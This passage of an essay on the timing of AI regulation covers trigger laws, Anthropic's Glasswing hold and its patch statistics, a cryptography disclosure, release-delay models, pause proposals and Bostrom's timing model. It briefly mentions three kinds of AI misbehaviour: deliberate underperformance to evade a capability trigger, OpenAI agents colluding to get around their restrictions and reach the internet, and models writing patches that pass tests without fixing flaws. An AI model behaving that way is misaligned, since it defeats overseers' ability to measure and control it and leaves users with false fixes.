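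The argument also assumes, as Collingridge's dilemma does, that the government will learn something by waiting, but a few companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models. Rinehart writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". That is a good reason to pass reporting rules early, since they are cheap and produce the information a legislature would be waiting for. The option argument is therefore much stronger against licences than against reporting rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and Leicht supports transparency rules too.

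### Laws that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also pass a law now that takes effect only if a specified condition is met. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes laws with triggers and sliding scales, such as licensing that becomes stricter as models become more powerful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have made similar voluntary promises to adopt certain safeguards if their models reach certain capabilities. Skladany objects that such promises carry no penalties and don't bind every developer. A law would fix both problems, and companies would know in advance what to expect.

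Leicht considers a law that takes effect only once a condition is met appealing in theory but poor in practice. A vague condition, such as the verdict of an expert panel, leaves companies unsure when the law will apply. If the condition is precise, such as a test score, a developer could make its model underperform on purpose to stay outside the law. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no effect for years.

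Measurement is a serious problem for capability triggers, but less so for compute triggers. The 2023 order's reporting threshold was a compute trigger, and companies could work out for themselves whether a training run would cross it. It failed because a new president revoked the order, which can happen to any executive order. A trigger in a statute would be harder to remove. A sensible rule would probably use a compute trigger to require reports and tests, then impose stricter duties depending on the results, though this would only reduce Leicht's problem, not solve it.

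### When a crisis reopens the window

Lost political support can return. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible today and may become possible only after a disaster. They point out that Chernobyl led to international nuclear safety norms and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. Governments also strengthened their cybersecurity agencies after the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017.

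Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare before a crisis rather than wait for one, by drafting treaties, agreeing which risks are unacceptable, giving AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and defining the conditions that would activate them. In their case studies, governments responded best when they could build on existing institutions, experts and monitoring. The evidence is a small set of well-known crises, and they accept that crises often produce bad rules, citing Covid as one warning.

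The political opportunity to regulate sometimes returns without a disaster. In January 2025 the US government dropped its only compute-reporting rule, and by September 2026 senators were negotiating over a power to block models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, says recent advances in capability revived attention to the risks, even as federal officials opposed state laws.

But a crisis changes only the politics. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI by how easily they could recover it. Company influence and other countries' refusal to accept inspections are reversible, while algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse. If legislators drafted a licensing law today and passed it after a disaster in 2029, it would have the votes it needed. But if its threshold were still 10^26 operations,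 a capability that took that much compute in 2025 would by then take about an eightieth as much. The drafters would have to leave the threshold blank, and someone would have to keep track of what it should be until the law passed.

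## Holding back a model while defences are repaired

In a hold, a developer that has finished a model, or discovered something with it, keeps the model or discovery from the public while other people repair whatever it could damage. A hold comes later than licensing rules, which try to stop a dangerous model before a developer trains it. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The company gave it to organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix its flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

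### Time to adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends adapting to AI capabilities as well as controlling which systems developers build and how widely those systems spread. Most plans for managing AI risk focus on control, which gets harder as the number of developers grows and blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. Adaptation means reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread to a given extent. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. Against hacking, for example, updating software is a defence and restoring files from a backup is a remedy.

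Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for repairing defences an "adaptation buffer". It runs from the first demonstration of a capability until that capability becomes widely accessible (Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using the buffer well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading at all. The buffer always runs out because the cost of any given capability keeps falling.

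A hold lets defenders use a capability during the buffer while keeping it from attackers. Suppose an open-weight model will match the held model after L months, and defenders can repair p flaws a month. If they start D months late, then

$$\text{repairs made in time} = p\,(L - D)$$

With a nine-month buffer, each month of delay removes a ninth of the original benefit, so none is left after nine months. The decline is linear because old flaws don't produce new ones.

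A short delay can be less harmful than this for two reasons. If defenders could repair everything with two months to spare, the first two months of delay would do no harm. And if they repair the worst flaws first, a late start leaves mainly the least serious ones unrepaired.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched its programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had by then found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic offered participants free use of the model worth up to $100 million and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, whose code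 anyone can read and reuse.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations | Finding and fixing flaws in their own software and in open-source software |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare | The same |
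| 6 October | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access | Security work, with fewer automatic blocks |
| 8 October | Open-source projects that ask for a scan | Receiving the findings, without access to the model |

The June group started eight weeks after the first. If the buffer is nine months, those organisations lost about a fifth of it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of the new members, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people, so the lost weeks may have mattered. But each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, with good reason, because every additional organisation with access is another place the capability could leak from.

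Flaws have proved easier to find than to repair. In May an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It also reported that some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they needed more time to write repairs. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include patched flaws, so it is a poor guide to how long the others will remain unpatched.

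### How much have maintainers fixed?

The best-known count comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. He went through Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 2 November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so 4.3% of the 5,083 had been fixed. Poireault (2026) reported the count for Infosecurity Magazine in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had not replied to the magazine by the time it published.

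Anthropic's dashboard for the same date gives a higher figure of 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported, or 12.4% (Anthropic, 2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, explains that the dashboard includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The 217 are only the entries that the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also suggests that 217 is too low, as it found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws.

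Both counts also leave out repairs Glasswing's partners make to their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than VulnCheck's count for all open-source software. Companies can fix their own code without waiting for a volunteer. Business customers used an older public Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

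Other problems make the number of reported flaws too high. Outside security firms had checked only part of what Anthropic sent to maintainers.

| Stage, at 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Of these, reported without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
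| Patched | 629 |

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and had gone through 34 of them by early November. He rejected 19 as not being security flaws and confirmed six, all of low severity. If other projects have had similar experiences, maintainers have fewer real flaws to repair than the number reported, but they spend a lot of their time checking the reports.

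VulnCheck misreads another figure in the ledger. Entries marked as duplicates rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, and Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first while Anthropic's reports waited. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for a flaw that Anthropic had recorded twice. The rise therefore reflects repeated entries in Anthropic's own records and is no evidence of how quickly outsiders find the same flaws.

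### The monthly rate

The value of the hold depends more on the rate of repair than on the share of flaws repaired. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97, according to an email by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Over the next 5.4 months, maintainers patched 532 more, or about 100 a month, while Anthropic reported about 650 a month. Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals, so the true reporting rate was probably higher. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,450.

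At 100 fixes a month, maintainers would need almost four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. If half of the reports were false alarms, they would still need nearly two years. Recent reports don't fully explain why the share fixed is so low. Even if every patch so far had gone to a flaw reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed about two-fifths of the flaws reported by then after more than five months, or a little more if some were duplicates.

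The contact tracers in England had a similar problem, with a fixed number of workers and a growing pile of cases. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and that human checking was the bottleneck. By passing much of the checking to maintainers who volunteer for it, the company's new scanning service moves the bottleneck to the people who also have to write the patches.

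AI might write the patches too, and many of Glasswing's partners already use Mythos Preview for this. But when Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two slightly older models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on six complex flaws in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the models rarely produced a complete repair. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that a highly automated process was more likely to break something, hide a flaw or add a new one than to fix the original. Newer models may do better, and the researchers deliberately chose hard cases.

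More careful reporting would probably help as well. KIberblick, which runs its own much smaller search, has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, after checking each one and attaching proof. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Checking each flaw this way takes time, so it would be hard to do for 38,000.

A released patch also protects nobody until people install it. Once the patch is public, an attacker can study it to find the flaw, and anyone who has not updated is then in more danger. By convention, researchers publish a flaw's details 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out, to leave time for updates. These periods take up a large part of a nine-month buffer.

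So far attackers seem to have made little use of what Mythos Preview found. Of the 442 catalogued flaws, VulnCheck knows of only two that anyone has exploited. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low number is also consistent with the hold working, because attackers did not have the model.

### How long is the buffer?

In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies warned of a "limited window" for strengthening defences. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a joint statement by intelligence agencies that the timeline "is not years, it is months". These forecasts come from people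 who want others to act quickly, but they could still be right.

On 1 September, less than five months after Glasswing began, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The buffer survives a second careful company, but an open-weight model would end it, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

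In 2025, Epoch AI measured a lag of a year or less for open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip. Researchers at DeepSeek, which usually publishes its models' weights, estimated the lag in October 2026 at three to six months, or nine without distillation. The nine-month figure is probably the better guide here, because outsiders can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use. A hold may therefore lengthen the lag as well as let defenders use it for repairs. But all these figures describe general capability, and a developer could be further ahead or behind in hacking.

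If maintainers keep patching about 100 flaws a month, they will have fixed roughly 840 by early January 2027, nine months after Glasswing's launch. That is a sixth of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November. Doubling the rate of repair at the start would have achieved as much as doubling the length of the buffer, and was probably easier, because Anthropic can pay people to check and repair flaws but can't control when a competitor publishes a model.

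### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a hold on a finding rather than a model. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no software patch can remove them. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

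The repair is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards designed to withstand quantum computers. It uses different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now, but they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had also urged operators of national security systems to switch faster, ahead of a deadline on 1 January (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

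The two companies have given themselves up to seven months from the announcement. Nobody outside knows how long others will need to find the same weaknesses, but two laboratories found them independently within "recent months", which suggests that a third could. If the laboratories found them in September, say, a developer three months behind could find them in December, and one nine months behind in June 2027, just as the companies expect to finish. Under the old schedule of several years, the companies would almost certainly have finished too late.

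The announcement may also have shortened the time available for repairs. A researcher who knows that a weakness exists, and that current AI can find it, has much more reason to look for it. The companies had little choice, since they could hardly persuade everyone else to hurry without giving a reason. Their statement sets no deadline for others, and many organisations are likely to take far longer than two AI companies with a direct interest in the repairs.

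Delay may cause harm even before the weaknesses become public. If they affect encryption, and not only digital signatures, someone can record protected messages today and read them once the method is known. Switching to new encryption in June protects messages sent from then on, but not those already recorded. Each month of delay therefore exposes another month of messages, and this steady loss adds to the sudden one that occurs when attackers learn the method.

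Holding back a model makes sense only if there is something to repair. In July Anthropic had openly described two other attacks that Mythos Preview found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another that works on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them helped other researchers and endangered nobody. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought at the time that the ability to find such attacks had arrived at an ideal moment, because the world was already changing its cryptography and could still drop a weak candidate. The December findings fit his argument fairly well because the replacement standards already existed. This is a large advantage over Glasswing, where somebody has to write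 each repair separately.

### A new cliff with every model

In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. The company complied and later restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval, according to the announcements collected in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. No government could have suspended access to an open-weight model in this way.

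A decision to hold back a model's weights keeps its full value until the weights are published, then loses all of it. Theft has the same effect as publication, so a hold also depends on the developer's security. A developer also controls only its own model. The capability becomes available to everyone once any developer publishes a comparable model, so the date depends on the least cautious developer able to build one.

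The cliff applies to one level of capability at a time. Anthropic has restricted Mythos Preview and each of its successors, but it has to decide again with every new model. Suppose open-weight models stay nine months behind. If a developer doesn't hold back one model, defenders lose nine months to repair the flaws that only that model could find. If it holds back the next model, they still get nine months to repair the additional flaws that one can find. A developer that starts late therefore loses only the earlier repair periods, though defenders will have a larger backlog of old flaws to work through in each later one.

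Developers can also hold back only some of a model's abilities. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the public Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable passes high-risk requests to a weaker model or declines them. This gives the public most of the benefit while the other abilities stay restricted. It depends on the safeguards working, and in June Anthropic thought that no company yet had safeguards that were strong enough.

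### Can a compulsory delay make models worse?

These holds were mostly voluntary. A government could require one by making every developer wait for a set period before release. Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that such a rule would backfire.

In Qi's model, two companies develop competing AI systems. Quality rises with development time, and harm falls as quality rises. The first company to release gets most of the market, so both release too early. The government then requires each company to announce that its system is finished and wait before releasing it. Development must stop at the announcement, much as a drug company can't change a drug while regulators review it. Qi concludes that the companies will announce earlier to keep their original release date, and so release a worse system.

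In Qi's example, quality after t units of development time is 1 − e^(−t), and harm is the square of the shortfall from perfect quality. Without a rule, both companies release at time 0.38. The table shows the effects of a compulsory wait of 0.19 under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Development stops | Release | Quality | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
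| Development freezes, release date stays the same | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Development freezes, announcement comes at 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Development continues during the wait | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

Qi attributes the bad result to the freeze, and notes that quality would improve if companies could keep working while they waited. But the freeze is not enough to produce it. In Qi's formula, a company that announces at time a and then waits for a period Δ earns

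$$e^{-r(a+\Delta)} \times \text{value of quality at } a \times \text{market share}$$

where r is the rate at which the company discounts future profits. The wait multiplies every possible profit by the same factor, e^(−rΔ), for both companies. It therefore gives neither of them a reason to announce earlier. They should announce at 0.38 as before and release the same model later, as in the third row of the table. Quality falls only if the companies also insist on keeping their original release date, which Qi's proof asserts but does not derive. They might do so if they faced an outside deadline, such as the launch of a rival that the rule didn't cover.

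The assumption that better AI models do less harm is also a poor fit for holds. It suits a model that gives wrong medical advice, but Mythos Preview was dangerous because it was so good at finding flaws. Anthropic also did not freeze development during its hold, and trained several successors in that time. Qi's model leaves out the main benefit of a hold, because nobody in it uses the waiting time to repair anything outside the companies.

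Qi prefers a minimum standard that a model must meet before release, because a standard acts on quality directly. The equivalent for a hold would be to release the model once defenders had repaired a certain share of the serious flaws, whatever the date. That would remove the risk of ending the hold too soon. But maintainers now patch open-source software so slowly that another developer would probably publish a comparable model long before repairs reached that share.

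## A pause in AI development

In a pause, developers stop training more powerful models for a time, whereas a hold withholds one finished model. The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

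The signatories wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

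No leading developer paused. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its models outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That is a little harsh on Anthropic, which delayed the general release of Mythos Preview.

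Even with everyone's cooperation, a six-month pause in 2023 would probably have achieved little. Six months was far too short to set up new regulators. The European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect more than two years after the letter, and California's law took effect later still. Training compute was doubling every five to six months, so developers would have lost about one doubling, and they could have made up some of it afterwards with the chips Nvidia kept producing during the pause. Safety researchers would have had six more months with GPT-4, which was much weaker than the systems they were worried about.

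The best argument for pausing at that point is that a pause would have been easier to arrange, because only a handful of companies could train such a model. A first pause might have shown that these companies could agree to pause and check each other's compliance.

### From six months to a ban

Later proposals go much further.

| Proposal | What would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
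| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms | No end date |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Data centre bill, March 2026 | Construction of new data centres | When Congress passes AI safeguards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI | Ban: never. Pause: when a new department has set rules |

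Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, would almost certainly kill everyone. They want a worldwide treaty with no end date. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. The Statement on Superintelligence, another open letter from the Future of Life Institute, has more than 134,000 signatures.

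The September bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar and has not become law. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

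The bill's pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 FLOP or more, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. This is also the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

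The bill's sponsors point to recent incidents, such as one in July when more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet and worked together to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

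The bill bans superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticizes this wording, noting that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as automating such research. On that reading, the bill would make it illegal to develop, fund or even possess models that people already use. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against AI that designs and builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

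Others object to one country acting alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but opposes a permanent and unilateral ban. Casar told reporters that some people in the technology industry had similarly objected to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei have said they would support slowing down if others did too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. But President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

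The bill's condition for ending the pause is also odd, because the length of the pause could depend on things that have little to do with whether the models have become safer. A government that was slow to hire would lengthen the pause, and one that wanted to end it could rush out weak rules.

### How long is worth waiting?

Bostrom's paper is the most detailed attempt to work out how long a pause should last. It begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended would develop medicine good enough to keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when

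$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers have, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. A patient can also postpone surgery in the hope of finding a better surgeon, and the rest of the paper is about how long to postpone superintelligence.

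A simplified version of the model shows how the balance works. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone, k the rate at which safety work reduces that chance, and m the rate at which people die of ordinary causes. Waiting lowers the risk by kp per year. It also costs the lives of people who die before the launch, at rate m, although a share p of them would have died in the launch anyway. The gain and the loss are equal when

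$$kp = m(1 - p), \quad \text{or} \quad p = \frac{m}{m + k}$$

While the risk is above this level, waiting saves more lives than it loses. Suppose m is 0.025 (one person in 40 dies each year), k is 0.5 (the risk falls by 39% over a year), and the risk starts at 20%. The first month of waiting lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, while about 0.17% of people die that month who would otherwise have survived. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 0.025/0.525, or about 4.8%, which takes about 2.9 years. Launching at once would kill 20% of people on average. With the wait, about 7% die of ordinary causes before the launch, and the total expected loss is about 11%.

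This version leaves out the value of people's lives before the launch and discounting, which gives less weight to later years. Bostrom's basic model includes the years before launch, but in this example including them lengthens the wait by only about three weeks, because they are so few compared with 1,400.

Bostrom's own results cover a wide range of assumptions.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
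|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

The wait is usually short when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If the risk falls by 99% a year, most of it is gone within months, and people gain little by waiting for the rest to go. If a 50% risk falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point. In that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so the wait does more harm than good. The wait is longest when progress is slow enough to take years but fast enough to be worth waiting for. Very slow progress can also justify a long wait if the starting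 risk is high enough, since most of the people who die during the wait would have died in the launch too.

When safety progress is slow, the recommended wait depends heavily on the model's assumptions. With a 50% starting risk and progress of 1% a year, the basic model gives an immediate launch, but discounting future years at 3% changes that to a wait of 29 years. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the result is an immediate launch again. Also assuming that each extra year of life matters less than the one before gives a wait of 4.4 years. With progress of 50% a year, the same four versions all give waits of between 3.2 and 3.9 years. The models are therefore fairly informative about when to launch if safety research works well, but of very little use otherwise.

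### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses steadily. Before artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI about as capable as people in all areas) exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to it. Once it exists, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions, adjust it, and use its abilities in their own research. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore assumes that safety progress is rapid at first once AGI exists, then slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

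| Phase after AGI exists | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of the starting risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| 2d | Unlimited | 2% | – |

Almost half of the risk disappears in the first 1.3 years, and only another eighth in the next five. In this scenario, the best pause lasts 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

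These are the points at which phases 2a, 2b and 2c end. The advice to pause for "months or a small number of years" therefore comes largely from the lengths Bostrom chose for the phases, and nobody has measured how long such a burst would last. The burst is plausible, since engineers usually learn more from testing a machine than from studying an earlier one.

If decision-makers could also change how soon AGI arrives, speeding it up would be best in many of the models. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the risk would be 20% if AGI arrived today. The best plan is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. A pause before AGI would do harm here, because people would keep dying while safety research progressed slowly. Bostrom summarises this plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is 95% instead, the best plan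 no longer includes any acceleration.

The last version adds safety tests for decision-makers who don't know how dangerous the system is. They begin by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, and run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. They launch if the tests go well and wait if they go badly, rather than choosing a date in advance. With the phases in the table, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system started with a risk of 1%, and 8.9 years if it started with 99%.

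Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause. In that scenario, it raises the average wait from 3.9 years to just over 5 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress in phase 2c is 10% a year instead of 5%, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk at launch rises slightly because people stop waiting once a system passes. The gains are small in all eight scenarios, partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and often miss problems. The gains also depend on someone being willing to stop when a system fails a test.

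### Who counts

All of these models count only people who are alive now. Bostrom says so and leaves the interests of future generations for later work, but the result depends on this choice. In the worked example, about 7% of people die during the wait, and the model does not count babies born in the meantime.

If future generations count equally, ordinary deaths are still bad but don't end humanity. The main downside of waiting is then the chance that something else, such as a war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. The model in Binder (2021), which Bostrom describes in a note, uses essentially the same rule as the example above, with m standing for that background risk.

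Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, the starting risk is 20%, and k is 0.5. Counting future generations as well as existing people then raises the best wait from 2.9 years to 9.2 and lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 4.8% to 0.2%. The difference is far larger when progress is slower. If k is 0.05, someone who counts only existing people should launch at once, while someone who counts future generations should wait about 46 years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long waits could be right for someone who counts future generations, if the waits made extinction less likely. A higher background risk would shorten the wait, and any advanced AI already deployed might well raise that risk.

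Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Bostrom more about the size of the risk than about his method. With a starting risk of 99% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best wait in his basic model is 35 years. With no safety progress, it is best to wait forever. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore support a ban of several decades even if they counted only people alive today.

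Other opponents argue that exposing the whole species to even a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be irresponsible. Bostrom correctly replies that refusing would also lead to deaths, but the comparison with surgery is flawed because a launch would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would refuse it, whereas a patient decides only for himself. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, and young and comfortable people have more to lose.

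The urgency also depends on the assumption that only superintelligence could make lives much longer. If ordinary medicine reduced the death rate during the pause to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best wait for a 50% risk in the phased scenario would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to almost 15 with a lower discount rate.

### How a pause can backfire

After presenting the models, Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could do harm. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Warnings that don't come true can discredit the people who gave them. Governments may write rules that produce paperwork instead of safety, or exempt military projects and so push research into secret programmes with less oversight. Work may move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries.

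An international agreement creates other dangers. Some countries may cheat, and others may start a conflict because they suspect cheating. Policing a strict ban could require intrusive powers that governments keep afterwards. A temporary pause could also become permanent, which in Bostrom's view would mean losing the cures AI could bring as well as avoiding its risks.

This list doesn't say how likely each possibility is, and some of them conflict, since a pause can hardly both collapse through cheating and become a permanent worldwide ban. But the list shows that who pauses matters as much as how long they pause.

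Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer, acting alone, uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead. A lead of three or four months would cover phase 2a, which removes 30% of the risk in his example, but little of phase 2b. A government moratorium could last longer but carries more of the dangers on the list. The United States and China might avoid some of those dangers by agreeing to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

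### Chips and ideas that accumulate

The objection most relevant to timing is the "overhang". During a pause in training, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these at once, so AI advances suddenly and may soon reach the level it would have reached without the pause.

Suppose training compute normally grows fourfold each year and better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Effective compute, which combines the two, then grows 12-fold each year. The table shows a two-year pause.

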